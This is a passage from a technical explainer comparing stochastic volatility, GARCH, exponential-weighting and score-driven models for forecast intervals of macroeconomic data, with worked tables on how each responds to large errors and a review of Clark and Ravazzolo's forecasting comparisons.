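| 0.01 | × 0.71 | × 0.93 |
| 1 | × 1.06 | × 1.00 |
| 3 | × 1.16 | × 1.35 |
| 5 | × 1.21 | × 1.74 |
| 10 | × 1.29 | × 2.68 |

An error of ten standard deviations raises estimated volatility by a factor of only 2.7, because the estimate is a compromise between two almost impossible explanations, an extreme draw of z and a huge jump in volatility. Under the new estimate, the error is still 3.7 standard deviations. A tenfold rise in volatility would explain the error better, but it would require log variance to rise by 4.6, which is more than eight times the standard deviation of the forecaster's uncertainty about it.

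The mode is probably a good approximation here. In Lange's simulations of ten models, filters of this kind predicted about as accurately as simulation methods that are much slower. The seven-part mixture also gives nearly the same answer. An error of ten standard deviations almost certainly comes from the component with variance 0.17, and a Kalman update with that component raises volatility by a factor of 2.7.

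Simpler approximations can fail badly after large surprises. Lange, van Os and van Dijk (2025), in *Implicit score-driven filters for time-varying parameter models*, compare updates that use the full density with updates that replace it by a straight line at the predicted value. The two nearly agree for small surprises. But for an error of ten standard deviations, a straight-line update with a gain of 0.132 would raise log variance by about 13 (0.132 × (100 − 1)) and multiply volatility by about 680.

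### Why the estimate rises faster than it falls

The formula for x also limits how far one error can lower the estimate, but not how far one can raise it. Even an error of zero makes x only −V/2, or −0.15, which reduces volatility by 7 percent. This asymmetry comes from the likelihood, since a small error is quite ordinary when volatility is high but a large one is nearly impossible when volatility is low.

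Suppose true volatility jumps from 1 to 4 and stays there, and every error equals the true volatility. The left half of the table shows the estimate rising over time. The right half starts with an estimate of 4 and shows it falling after true volatility returns to 1. Coverage is for an interval of one estimated standard deviation either side of the forecast, and should be 68 percent. The calculation again uses φ = 0.04 and the posterior mode, and updates V each quarter with the curvature at the mode.

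| Errors observed since the change | Estimate after a rise to 4 | Coverage | Estimate after a fall to 1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 20% | 4.00 | over 99% |
| 1 | 1.54 | 30% | 3.73 | over 99% |
| 2 | 1.84 | 35% | 3.45 | over 99% |
| 4 | 2.27 | 43% | 2.90 | over 99% |
| 8 | 2.87 | 53% | 1.98 | 95% |

The estimate rises above 2 after three quarters of turbulence, but takes eight quarters of calm to fall from 4 to below 2. If V stayed at its steady-state value, the rise would still take three quarters, but the fall would take 11. The fall takes only eight quarters in the table because small errors provide so little information that V grows, and a larger V makes each downward step larger.

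SV with this φ adapts slowly, but much faster than the 20-year rolling window. After the same year of large errors, coverage was 43 percent with SV and about 26 percent with the rolling window.

The table puts numbers on each of the three faults:

- **Missing the first large error.** The interval for the first turbulent quarter covers only 20 percent of outcomes. A higher gain would not help at all, since it acts only on errors that have already occurred. Publication delays can prolong the problem. In the survey data that Clark and colleagues use, a forecast made in the middle of one quarter can draw on errors only up to the quarter before.
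- **Widening too slowly.** After a full year of turbulence the interval is still little more than half as wide as it should be. A larger φ would shorten this delay, at the price of noisier intervals in normal times.
- **Staying wide too long.** A year after calm returns, the interval is nearly three times too wide. A larger φ helps here too, but it also makes the initial rise larger, so an isolated error does more damage.

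An isolated large error is the hardest case for a random-walk model, which treats every change in volatility as permanent. Suppose there is one error of five standard deviations but true volatility doesn't change. The estimate jumps to 1.74, and after ordinary errors it is still 1.52 a year later and 1.30 after two years. Log variance takes about eight quarters to lose half of the jump, longer than the half-life of 4.9 quarters in the gain calculation. This is because the large error is strong evidence about volatility and so reduces V, which makes the estimate respond less over the next few quarters to the small errors that would bring it back down.

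### Why charts of past volatility hide the delay

A filtered estimate of a quarter's volatility uses errors up to that quarter, while a smoothed estimate also uses later ones. Step 3 of the MCMC procedure draws the whole volatility path from all the errors, so the charts in most papers show smoothed estimates. The two estimates coincide only in the last quarter of the sample, where a forecast starts.

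With a gain of 0.132, Lange's smoothing formula makes each quarter's smoothed estimate of log variance equal to 13 percent of that quarter's filtered estimate plus 87 percent of the next quarter's smoothed estimate. Later data therefore affect earlier estimates in the chart. The table shows how much of a lasting jump in log variance each estimate captures on average, if the jump is small enough for the gain to be accurate.

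| Quarter | Filtered | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Four quarters before the jump | 0% | 30% |
| One quarter before | 0% | 46% |
| First quarter at the new level | 13% | 54% |
| Fourth quarter at the new level | 43% | 70% |
| Eighth quarter at the new level | 68% | 83% |

In a smoothed chart, volatility starts to climb well before the shock, and nearly half of the rise appears by the quarter before it. A forecaster working at the time would not have seen any of this early rise, because smoothing estimates it using data from after the shock.

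Kim and colleagues plotted filtered and smoothed estimates of volatility for the sterling–dollar rate, and the filtered estimate lagged the smoothed one. Because volatility was gradually falling, this lag also kept the filtered estimate slightly higher through most of the sample. Survey forecast errors show a similar lag around recessions.

Even a filtered estimate can depend on later data. Kim and colleagues ran their filter with parameters estimated from the whole sample, so later data affected how quickly the estimate responded in the early years. To reproduce what a forecaster could have known, a study has to re-estimate the model, including φ, at every forecast origin, as Clark and colleagues do.

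### What sets the speed

The prior on φ matters because φ determines the gain. Many macroeconomists centre it on 0.04. Clark and colleagues do so for their survey errors, in line with earlier studies of inflation and of VARs. *Modelling and Forecasting Macroeconomic Risk with Time Varying Skewness Stochastic Volatility Models* (2023) uses an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters 5 and 0.16, whose mean is also 0.04.

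That second prior is narrow. It assigns a probability of 0.4 percent to values of φ above 0.16 and 0.04 percent to values below 0.01, so before any data arrive it nearly rules out half-lives shorter than 2.5 quarters or longer than about 10. By contrast, *Dynamic Shrinkage Priors for Large Time-varying Parameter Regressions* (2020) uses a gamma distribution with both parameters equal to one half, which has a mean of 1 and assigns a probability of 69 percent to values above 0.16.

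A prior can also make the estimate move too much. An inverse-gamma prior puts almost no probability near zero, so it effectively rules out constant volatility. In simulations with constant or nearly constant variance, *Achieving Parsimony in Bayesian VARs with the Horseshoe Prior* (2017) found that the inverse-gamma prior produced spurious fluctuations in volatility. A half-Cauchy prior, which allows values close to zero, gave smoother estimates. At the extreme, the 2026 paper on on-line forecasting concentrates the prior for φ near zero to obtain its constant-variance benchmark from the same SV model.

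The data can outweigh the prior, but a single crisis is not enough. In step 4 of the MCMC procedure, the simulated φ depends on the average squared step in log variance, and the inverse-gamma prior above has the same weight as about ten extra quarters of data. In a sample of 160 quarters with an average squared step of 0.04, replacing one step with a doubling of volatility (a step of 1.39) raises the average φ from 0.040 to 0.051 and shortens the half-life from 4.9 quarters to 4.3. The effect would probably be smaller in practice, because the forecaster never observes the jump and smoothing tends to spread it over several quarters. Four equal steps that together double volatility add a quarter as much to the sum of squares as one large step.

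Mean reversion in log variance also changes the response. With φ = 0.04 and ρ = 0.9, so that a tenth of any deviation from normal disappears each quarter, the exact-likelihood gain falls from 0.132 to 0.074. The effect of a surprise on the estimate then has a half-life of 3.8 quarters instead of 4.9. As a result, the interval widens less during a shock and narrows sooner afterward.

Finally, the delay is shorter when errors arrive more often. Harvey and colleagues modeled the volatility of four daily exchange rates as a random walk and estimated φ at between 0.0034 and 0.0194. At those values, the linear filter's half-life is 11 to 26 trading days, or about two to five weeks, compared with nearly two years for quarterly data and a φ of 0.04. Monthly data would also shorten the delay for macroeconomic forecasters. A φ of 0.04 a quarter is equivalent to 0.013 a month, and with three errors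 a quarter instead of one, the exact-likelihood half-life falls from about 15 months to 8.5.

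## How models driven by recent errors respond, and how long the response lasts

GARCH and related models replace the hidden variance with a formula. Once the latest error is known, next quarter's variance follows from it by arithmetic. Koopman (2020), in *The Econometrics of Time-Varying Parameters*, writes both kinds of model with the same equation:

next value = constant + weight × current value + innovation

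In an SV model the value is the log variance, and the innovation is unobserved random noise. In a GARCH model the value is the variance itself, and the innovation is calculated from the latest error. Below, σ²(t) is the variance that such a formula gives for quarter t, using errors up to quarter t−1.

### ARCH and GARCH

The oldest of these models is ARCH, short for autoregressive conditional heteroscedasticity (heteroscedasticity means that the variance changes). Engle (1982), in *Autoregressive Conditional Heteroscedasticity with Estimates of the Variance of United Kingdom Inflation*, proposed it after earlier work by McNees had found that large and small forecast errors cluster in time. Its simplest version is

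σ²(t+1) = ω + α·e(t)²

The forecaster estimates ω and α from past data and then holds them fixed. If both are 0.5, the long-run variance is 1. An error of 4 raises the next quarter's variance to 8.5 and its volatility to 2.9. If that quarter's error is 1, the variance returns to 1 in the quarter after. In Engle's words, "the memory is confined to one period."

Each error is normally distributed given the previous one, but the errors taken together have fat tails. Their kurtosis is 3(1 − α²)/(1 − 3α²), which is 9 when α is 0.5 and infinite once α reaches 0.58.

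Engle applied a version that uses several past errors to British inflation and found that its variance rose substantially in the 1970s. He also warned that errors may cluster because the forecasting equation is missing a variable or because of a structural change, in which case finding the cause would be better than modelling the variance. ARCH models are now more common in finance, but their first applications were to quarterly inflation, as the Bank of England paper *Modelling UK inflation uncertainty* points out.

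A longer memory requires more past errors in the formula, each with its own weight to estimate. Bollerslev (1986), in *Generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity*, avoided this by adding the current variance instead. The most common version, GARCH(1,1), is

σ²(t+1) = ω + α·e(t)² + β·σ²(t)

The current variance already contains the earlier errors, so their weights decline geometrically. The latest squared error has a weight of α, the one before it αβ, and the one before that αβ². With α = 0.10 and β = 0.85, these weights are 0.10, 0.085 and 0.072. Bollerslev found that GARCH fitted inflation better than ARCH and gave a more plausible account of how people learn about uncertainty.

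If α + β is below one, the variance has a long-run level of ω/(1 − α − β). With ω = 0.05 and the weights above, that level is 0.05/0.05 = 1.

GARCH is much easier to estimate than SV. For any trial values of ω, α and β, the forecaster runs the formula through the sample to get a variance for every quarter, then adds up the log densities of the errors. The maximum likelihood estimates are the values with the highest total. GARCH also fits into a VAR in the same way as SV. Clark and Ravazzolo gave each equation its own GARCH formula and linked the errors with the same triangular matrix.

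### Exponential weighting

A simpler formula has only one parameter:

σ²(t+1) = (1 − δ)·e(t)² + δ·σ²(t)

An exponentially weighted moving average of squared errors is GARCH with ω = 0 and α + β = 1. The forgetting factor, δ, is often chosen in advance. If δ is 0.90, the latest squared error has a weight of 10 percent, compared with 1.25 percent in a 20-year rolling window of quarterly errors. The weight on each error then shrinks gradually, rather than falling to zero all at once as it does when an error leaves a rolling window.

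Like random-walk SV, exponential weighting has no long-run level to which the variance returns. The linear SV filter averages the logs of squared errors, but exponential weighting averages the squared errors themselves, so a nearly perfect forecast can lower its variance estimate by at most 10 percent.

The method is useful in large VARs because it does not require simulating volatility paths. Clark and Ravazzolo cite work by Koop and Korobilis in which a shortcut of this kind improved both central and density forecasts.

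### Score-driven models

GARCH uses the squared error whatever the distribution of the errors. Creal, Koopman and Lucas (2011), in *Generalized Autoregressive Score Models with Applications*, instead derive the update from that distribution:

σ²(t+1) = ω + A·s(t) + B·σ²(t)

Here s(t) is based on the score, the derivative of the log density of the latest error with respect to the variance. A positive score means that a higher variance would have made the error more probable. For a normal distribution the log density is −½ log σ² − e²/(2σ²), plus a constant, and its derivative is

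(e² − σ²)/(2σ⁴)

Dividing this by the expected curvature of the log density, 1/(2σ⁴), leaves s = e² − σ². The update is then exactly GARCH, with α = A and β = B − A.

The result changes if the errors follow a Student-t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal. Its degrees of freedom, ν, control the tails, and smaller values make them fatter. The update becomes

s(t) = (1 + 3/ν)·[w(t)·e(t)² − σ²(t)]

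w(t) = (ν + 1)/(ν − 2 + e(t)²/σ²(t))

The weight w falls as the error grows. With ν = 5, w is 1.5 for an error of one standard deviation and 0.06 for an error of ten, and w·e² never exceeds six times the current variance. A fat-tailed distribution occasionally produces extreme errors even when the variance has not changed, so such an error is weaker evidence of a change. A GARCH model with Student-t errors has the fat-tailed density but keeps the ordinary GARCH update, so it does not limit the effect of extreme errors in this way.

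The forecaster estimates ω, A, B and ν by maximum likelihood. In *Adaptive models and heavy tails with an application to inflation forecasting*, Delle Monache and Petrella (2017) let the score drive both the coefficients and the volatility of an autoregression. They found the Student-t distribution crucial for well-calibrated density forecasts of inflation. In an earlier version of the paper, they show that their framework includes forgetting-factor methods as special cases.

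A score-driven model can also update the log variance, which keeps the variance positive. But if the errors are normal, a single large error can raise volatility far too much. The scaled score is then e²/σ² − 1, so if its coefficient A is 0.10, an error of ten standard deviations raises log variance by 9.9 and multiplies volatility by about 140. Lange, van Os and van Dijk found the same failure in straight-line updates. Student-t errors prevent it by capping the score.

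### The response to one large error

The table shows how much one error changes the volatility estimate for the next quarter. The GARCH model has a constant of 0.05, an error weight of 0.10, a variance weight of 0.85 and a starting variance of 1. An error of three standard deviations therefore gives a variance of 0.05 + 0.10 × 9 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.80, and a volatility of 1.34. The Student-t score model has ω = 0.05, A = 0.10, B = 0.95 and ν = 5, and the SV model has the usual φ of 0.04.

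| Size of the error, in predicted standard deviations | GARCH | Student-t score | SV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 0.95 | × 0.92 | × 0.93 |
| 1 | × 1.00 | × 1.04 | × 1.00 |
| 3 | × 1.34 | × 1.25 | × 1.35 |
| 5 | × 1.84 | × 1.30 | × 1.74 |
| 10 | × 3.30 | × 1.33 | × 2.68 |
| 20 | × 6.40 | × 1.34 | × 4.41 |

Exponential weighting with δ = 0.90 gives the same first response as GARCH, because 0.90 × 1 equals 0.05 + 0.85 × 1.

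GARCH and SV respond almost identically to errors of up to about five standard deviations. Beyond that, GARCH reacts more because it adds a tenth of the squared error to the variance, however large the error is. For very large errors, GARCH's estimated volatility rises to about 32 percent of the error (the square root of 0.10). In the SV model, this percentage falls from 27 for an error of ten standard deviations to 22 for one of twenty, because the model attributes a larger share of a more extreme error to the random draw z.

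The Student-t model responds almost equally to errors of five and twenty standard deviations. Its response can never exceed 34 percent, which is the GARCH response to an error of three standard deviations. This limit is ideal if the error was a fluke, but a drawback if volatility really has risen. After two errors of four standard deviations, the Student-t estimate is 1.60 and the GARCH estimate is 1.94.

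The close match between GARCH and SV depends on the parameters. If the GARCH error weight were 0.20 and the variance weight 0.75, an error of five standard deviations would raise volatility by a factor of 2.41 instead of 1.84. If φ were 0.16, the SV factor would be 2.11 instead of 1.74. Either model can respond faster, so calling SV slow compared with GARCH makes little sense without giving the parameters of both.

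These models, like SV, do not widen their intervals before the first large error. When uncertainty about the current variance is included, SV assigns a probability of about 1 in 470 to an error of more than four times the median volatility. GARCH with normal errors has thinner tails and assigns a far lower probability. SV's fatter tails improve its log score when the shock arrives but barely change its 68 percent interval.

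### Lasting changes and isolated errors

The next table repeats the earlier experiment in which true volatility rises from 1 to 4, or falls from 4 to 1, and every error equals the true volatility. Exponential weighting again has δ = 0.90.

| Errors observed since the change | SV, after a rise | GARCH, after a rise | Exponential, after a rise | SV, after a fall | GARCH, after a fall | Exponential, after a fall |
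|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.81 |
| 2 | 1.84 | 1.94 | 1.96 | 3.45 | 3.44 | 3.63 |
| 4 | 2.27 | 2.40 | 2.48 | 2.90 | 2.97 | 3.29 |
| 8 | 2.87 | 2.88 | 3.09 | 1.98 | 2.26 | 2.73 |

After a year of turbulence, a 68 percent interval covers 45 percent of outcomes with GARCH and 43 percent with SV. With these parameters, switching from SV to GARCH would therefore do very little to make intervals widen faster. After two years of calm, the GARCH interval is still more than twice as wide as it should be, and the SV interval is almost twice as wide.

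GARCH also adjusts only partway to a permanent change in volatility, because its long-run level is fixed until the forecaster re-estimates the model. If true volatility stayed at 4, the estimate would stop at 3.3, since the variance settles where σ² = 0.05 + 0.10 × 16 + 0.85σ², which gives σ² = 11. The interval would then cover 59 percent of outcomes indefinitely. If volatility fell permanently to 0.5, as it might in a change like the Great Moderation, the estimate would stop at 0.71 and the interval would stay 41 percent too wide. Random-walk SV and exponential weighting eventually reach the new level.

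If true volatility never changes and there is just one large error, the estimates compare as follows.

| Model and size of the isolated error | Immediately afterwards | After four ordinary errors | After eight ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SV, 5 | 1.74 | 1.52 | 1.30 |
| GARCH, 5 | 1.84 | 1.50 | 1.29 |
| Exponential, 5 | 1.84 | 1.60 | 1.43 |
| SV, 10 | 2.68 | 2.28 | 1.79 |
| GARCH, 10 | 3.30 | 2.48 | 1.92 |
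| Exponential, 10 | 3.30 | 2.74 | 2.29 |

Here too SV and GARCH behave almost identically after an error of five standard deviations. After an error of ten, the GARCH interval starts out 23 percent wider than the SV interval and is still slightly wider two years later.

### How the variance forecast changes with the horizon

The comparison so far covers intervals for the next quarter. GARCH and random-walk SV differ much more in their intervals for one and two years ahead, which central banks also publish.

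For GARCH, the forecaster does not yet know next quarter's error, but its expected square is σ²(t+1). The expected variance in the quarter after that is therefore ω + (α + β)·σ²(t+1). Repeating this step gives the forecast variance n quarters ahead:

σ̄² + (α + β)ⁿ⁻¹ · [σ²(t+1) − σ̄²]

where σ̄² is the long-run level, ω/(1 − α − β). The gap from the long-run level shrinks by a factor of α + β each quarter. With exponential weighting α + β is one, so the forecast variance is the same at every horizon.

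In the SV models, future log variance is normally distributed, and the average of a variable whose log is normal is exp(mean + ½ × variance). For random-walk SV, each quarter beyond the first adds φ to the variance of log λ and leaves its mean unchanged. If next quarter's variance is λ(t+1), the forecast variance n quarters ahead is

λ(t+1) · exp[(n − 1)·φ/2]

It never reverts and in fact rises slightly. For stationary SV, the mean of log λ moves back towards μ, and the variance of log λ approaches a limit. The forecast variance is

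exp{μ + ρⁿ⁻¹·[log λ(t+1) − μ] + ½·φ·(1 − ρ²⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾)/(1 − ρ²)}

The table shows the forecast standard deviations these formulas give after a shock has raised next quarter's volatility to 2. The normal level of volatility is 1 (μ = 0) in the models that have one, and φ is 0.04. The calculations assume that next quarter's variance is known and that the series does not depend on its own past.

| Model | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 8 quarters ahead |
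|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk SV | 2.00 | 2.06 | 2.15 |
| Exponential weighting | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| GARCH, α + β = 0.95 | 2.00 | 1.89 | 1.76 |
| Stationary SV, ρ = 0.9 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 1.45 |
| Stationary SV, ρ = 0.8 | 2.00 | 1.46 | 1.19 |
| Stationary SV, ρ = 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 1.02 |

The increase in the first row comes from a few simulated paths that reach very high volatility and raise the average variance. The middle 68 percent of outcomes stays within about 2 points of the forecast at all three horizons, but a 95 percent interval widens.

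In a GARCH model the variance reverts to its normal level, while in a stationary SV model the log of the variance does. This difference matters a great deal after a large shock. Suppose next quarter's volatility is 3 and the normal level is 1. The GARCH forecast takes 37 more quarters, over nine years, to fall below 1.5. The stationary SV forecast takes 11 quarters if ρ is 0.9. Even if ρ is 0.95, equal to α + β in the GARCH model, it takes 25 quarters.

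For an autoregression with coefficient b, the variance of the forecast for quarter t+n is the sum, over each quarter i from 1 to n, of

b²⁽ⁿ⁻ⁱ⁾ × (forecast variance for quarter t+i)

For growth with b = 0.5, this hardly changes the comparison. With GARCH, the interval eight quarters ahead is 1.77 times as wide as it would be with a constant volatility of 1, instead of 1.76 times. Unemployment and interest rates are much more persistent. If b is 1, the errors accumulate, and the ratio at eight quarters is 1.88 for GARCH and 1.70 for stationary SV with ρ = 0.9. Mean reversion in volatility narrows long-horizon intervals less for these series, because the forecast error still includes the shocks from the volatile quarters at the start.

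### Forecast decay and actual decay

A model's forecast of how volatility will subside can be very different from how its estimate falls once calm returns. In GARCH, the forecast assumes that future squared errors will on average equal the forecast variance, so the gap shrinks by a factor of α + β = 0.95 a quarter. But if errors immediately return to their ordinary size of 1, the next variance is

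σ²(t+1) = 0.05 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.85·σ²(t)

and the gap from the normal level shrinks by a factor of 0.85. Half of it disappears in 4.3 quarters, instead of the 13.5 that the model forecast.

The table gives both half-lives for each model, measured in log variance for SV and in variance for the others. The SV figures in the last column come from the gain formula for small surprises and don't include the extra delay after a very large error.

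| Model | Half-life in the forecast, quarters | Half-life once errors are ordinary, quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Random-walk SV, φ = 0.04 | No decay | 4.9 |
| Stationary SV, φ = 0.04, ρ = 0.9 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| GARCH, α = 0.10, β = 0.85 | 13.5 | 4.3 |
| Exponential weighting, δ = 0.90 | No decay | 6.6 |

A random-walk SV model forecasts as if a rise in volatility were permanent, but its volatility estimate still falls as small errors arrive. The rise therefore widens the model's two-year forecast, but the intervals it produces next year will be just as wide, on average, only if the turbulence continues.

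After an error of ten standard deviations, for example, a GARCH model raises its volatility estimate to 3.30 and forecasts volatility of 2.75 eight quarters later. If the errors in between are all ordinary, its estimate by then is 1.92. The forecast is higher because it also allows for more large errors.

Forecast intervals can stay wide too long for two reasons. If the two-year interval published during a crisis is too wide, the model probably needs stronger mean reversion. If next-quarter intervals are still too wide a year after the crisis, either the volatility estimate is responding too slowly to small errors or the original shock raised it too much. Stronger mean reversion helps with both problems, whereas a Student-t score mainly limits the initial jump.

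### Comparisons on simulated and real data

True volatility cannot be observed in real data, so it is hard to tell which model estimates it best. Koopman, Lucas and Scharth (2012), in *Predicting Time-Varying Parameters with Parameter-Driven and Observation-Driven Models*, avoided this problem by simulating data with a known variance. For each type of process, they generated 1,000 series of 4,000 observations, estimated the models on the first half of each series, and predicted the variance one period ahead throughout the second half.

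The table shows the mean squared error of the predicted variance, relative to that of a correctly specified model with estimated parameters. In the stochastic volatility process, log variance has a ρ of 0.98 and a φ of 0.0225. The Student-t processes have ten degrees of freedom, and the score-driven models update log variance.

| Process that generated the data | SV | GARCH | Score, normal errors | Score, Student-t errors |
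|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV, normal errors | 1.000 | 1.038 | 1.203 | 1.009 |
| SV, Student-t errors | 1.000 | 1.145 | – | 1.004 |
| Score, normal errors | 8.039 | 6.253 | 1.000 | – |
| Score, Student-t errors | 1.994 | 3.426 | – | 1.000 |

When the data came from an SV process, the Student-t score model's error was less than 1 percent larger than that of SV itself. This was true even when the SV errors were normal, because an SV forecast still has fat tails in that case. The score model with normal errors did much worse, as its very strong response to large errors would suggest. GARCH's error was only 4 percent larger than SV's when the SV errors were normal, but 15 percent larger when they had fat tails.

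The ratios of 8 and 6 in the third row are large because they are measured against a tiny error. In a score-driven process, past data determine the next variance exactly, so the correct model's only errors come from estimating its parameters. SV's mean squared error there was 0.180, less than a third of the 0.558 it had when SV was the true process.

On data from the SV process with normal errors, knowing the true parameters would have reduced SV's mean squared error by 2.7 percent, three times the loss from using the Student-t score model instead of SV. The parameters were estimated from 2,000 observations, equivalent to 500 years of quarterly data. With a realistic macroeconomic sample, poorly estimated parameters would probably matter more than the choice between SV and a Student-t score model.

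Koopman and colleagues also tested whether a forecaster could identify the better model from its forecasting record. They used model confidence sets, which keep every model that cannot be statistically distinguished from the best one at the 90 percent confidence level. They assumed that the forecaster had a noisy but separate measurement of the true variance. When the data came from the SV process with normal errors, SV stayed in the set in 86 percent of samples and GARCH in 84 percent after 100 forecasts. After 2,000 forecasts, the figures were 97 and 71 percent.

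The journal version, by Koopman, Lucas and Scharth (2016), adds an extensive study of volatility forecasting on real data. The study supports the main findings from the simulations, that score-driven models perform about as well as SV-type models and better than models such as GARCH. Creal and colleagues studied credit ratings for more than 8,000 US companies over almost 30 years. Their score-driven model gave nearly the same probabilities of default and rating changes as a model with a hidden random process, and took much less computing time.

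The result for 100 forecasts is the most relevant to quarterly macroeconomic forecasting, because 100 quarters is 25 years of data. A record of that length was rarely enough to rule out GARCH when SV was the true process, even with a separate measurement of the variance, which macroeconomists usually lack.

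## Which volatility model has forecast macroeconomic data best

On real macroeconomic data, SV models have clearly produced better density forecasts than models with constant variance. Their advantage over GARCH is smaller and varies between series, and little of it seems to come from reacting faster to shocks.

Much of the early evidence compared SV only with a constant variance. Clark (2011) studied real-time VAR forecasts for the United States. According to Clark and Ravazzolo's summary of that study, SV made density forecasts more accurate in both autoregressions and Bayesian VARs. D'Agostino, Gambetti and Giannone (2013) let the forecasting coefficients drift as well as the volatilities, and this combination improved both central and density forecasts.

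### The main test of SV against GARCH

Clark and Ravazzolo ran the most direct comparison of SV with GARCH on macroeconomic series. They forecast GDP growth, inflation, unemployment and the three-month government bill rate in the United States and the United Kingdom, at horizons of one to eight quarters. Their paper appeared in a journal in 2015, but the numbers here come from the 2012 draft.

The American forecasts cover 1985 to mid-2011. For each quarter, Clark and Ravazzolo took the growth and inflation figures available in the middle of that quarter, re-estimated every model on a sample starting in 1955, and made new forecasts. The data ended a quarter earlier, so the one-quarter-ahead forecast is for that same quarter. They scored growth and inflation forecasts against the second published estimate, because forecasters could not have foreseen how statisticians would later redefine GDP.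 The British forecasts start in 1990 according to the draft's text, but in 1985 according to its table headings.

Each of the four variables had its own autoregression, and a VAR included all four. Both types of model had three versions, with a constant variance, GARCH or random-walk SV. The table shows each model's average CRPS for the United States divided by that of the constant-variance model of the same type, so values below one are improvements.

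| Variable and horizon | Autoregression, GARCH | Autoregression, SV | VAR, GARCH | VAR, SV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 1 quarter | 0.903 | 0.891 | 1.003 | 0.864 |
| Growth, 8 quarters | 0.956 | 0.911 | 1.130 | 0.927 |
| Inflation, 1 quarter | 0.994 | 0.873 | 1.165 | 0.954 |
| Inflation, 8 quarters | 0.977 | 0.900 | 1.158 | 0.887 |
| Unemployment, 1 quarter | 0.952 | 0.976 | 1.323 | 0.922 |
| Unemployment, 8 quarters | 0.994 | 0.986 | 1.070 | 1.001 |
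| Bill rate, 1 quarter | 0.756 | 0.936 | 1.000 | 0.822 |
| Bill rate, 8 quarters | 0.929 | 1.005 | 1.013 | 1.059 |

SV had a lower CRPS than GARCH in 53 of 64 comparisons across both countries, both types of model and all four horizons. But these comparisons are far from independent because they reuse the same outcomes, and the draft reports no significance tests. Clark and Ravazzolo conclude that SV forecasts better than the alternatives, somewhat for central forecasts and more strongly for density forecasts.

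The results for VARs with GARCH also look suspicious. GARCH includes a constant variance as a special case, yet its CRPS for American unemployment one quarter ahead was 32 percent worse than with a constant variance, while its root mean squared error was less than 1 percent worse. For British unemployment eight quarters ahead, its CRPS was about 3.5 times that of the constant-variance VAR. Differences in estimation may explain part of this. The VARs with SV and with a constant variance used a prior that pulled the forecasting coefficients towards zero, whereas the GARCH version centred its prior on conventional estimates. The GARCH version also used 7,000 simulation draws, against 45,000 for SV.

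The autoregressions therefore provide a fairer test. In these models, SV had the lower CRPS in 15 of 16 British comparisons but only 10 of 16 American ones. By the log predictive score, SV was better in nine of the 16 American comparisons. In the American data, SV was consistently better for growth and inflation, GARCH was consistently better for the bill rate, and results for unemployment were mixed.

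SV's advantage for inflation and growth probably comes from the Great Moderation. The evaluation starts in 1985, shortly after a lasting fall in volatility, and GARCH forecasts kept returning to a long-run variance estimated from a sample that included the volatile 1970s. For US inflation, SV improved the CRPS of the autoregression by 10 to 13 percent, depending on the horizon, while GARCH improved it by only 1 to 2 percent. Adapting better to a lasting fall in volatility doesn't imply that SV widens its forecast intervals quickly in a crisis.

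GARCH's success with the bill rate came largely from better central forecasts. Its root mean squared error one quarter ahead was 17 percent lower than with a constant variance, while SV's was 2 percent lower. A variance model affects the central forecast because estimation gives less weight to quarters with high variance. The bill rate result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of interval width either.

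A model that improves a lot with SV can still forecast worse than a simpler one. For American growth one quarter ahead, adding SV to a constant-variance VAR reduced its CRPS from 0.384 to 0.332. A one-variable autoregression scored 0.329 with constant variance and 0.293 with SV, so a forecaster interested only in growth would have done better with the autoregression.

Clark and Ravazzolo also tried an autoregression with discrete breaks. Its coefficients and log variance stay fixed in most quarters and jump in others, with a prior probability of 20 percent that the variance jumps in any quarter. Its results were erratic, though it might be expected to catch sudden shocks better than a model with a slowly drifting variance. It matched SV for some inflation forecasts, but for American unemployment eight quarters ahead its CRPS was 41 percent worse than with a constant variance.

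### What the stationary versions show about persistence

In the VARs with stationary SV, log variance tends to return to a normal level. The next table shows each model's average log score for the United States minus the constant-variance VAR's score, so positive values are improvements.

| Volatility | Growth, 1 quarter | Unemployment, 1 quarter | Unemployment, 8 quarters | Unemployment, 8 quarters, to 2007 only |
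|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.193 | 0.162 | −0.707 | −0.065 |
| Persistence near 0.9 | 0.187 | 0.157 | −0.120 | −0.041 |
| Persistence near 0.8 | 0.132 | 0.119 | −0.054 | −0.029 |
| Persistence near 0.5 | 0.057 | 0.052 | −0.080 | −0.023 |

Reducing persistence to 0.5 removes about two-thirds of the model's improvement in forecasts one quarter ahead, while reducing it only to 0.9 removes almost none.

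At eight quarters, the random-walk version forecast unemployment very badly, and nearly all of the loss came after 2007. The averages imply that from 2008 it scored between 4.5 and 5 log points a quarter below the constant-variance VAR. This gap is too large to have come mainly from intervals that stayed wide for too long after the crisis. If two normal forecasts have the same centre and one is k times as wide as the other, the wider one can score at most log k lower. Excess width could therefore explain the gap only if the random-walk version's intervals were about 100 times as wide as the constant-variance VAR's.

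The intervals must therefore have been too narrow. Estimated volatility was low in 2006 and 2007, and a random walk projects that low level two years ahead. The stationary versions projected a rise back towards normal, which widened their forecast intervals for 2008 and 2009. Mean reversion helped by limiting the first of the three faults, missing the first large errors, not by shortening the period of wide intervals afterwards.

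The case for mean reversion is weaker under CRPS, which gives extreme misses less weight than the log score does. For the same eight-quarter unemployment forecasts, the CRPS ratio was 1.001 for the random walk and 1.008 for a persistence of 0.9. For inflation, the random walk was better even by the log score, with a gain of 0.138 at eight quarters compared with 0.044. This fits Reifschneider and Tulip's finding that the crisis hardly changed the size of inflation errors. Forecasters concerned about rare, large rises in unemployment have good reason to choose a persistence of about 0.9 for unemployment, but not for inflation.

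Whether SV forecasts British growth better than a constant variance can depend on the score used. In the autoregression, the average log score eight quarters ahead was 0.272 better with SV than with a constant variance in the sample up to 2007, but 2.871 worse once the sample included 2008–2010. By CRPS, SV was still 8 percent better over the longer sample.

### What the averages hide about the crisis

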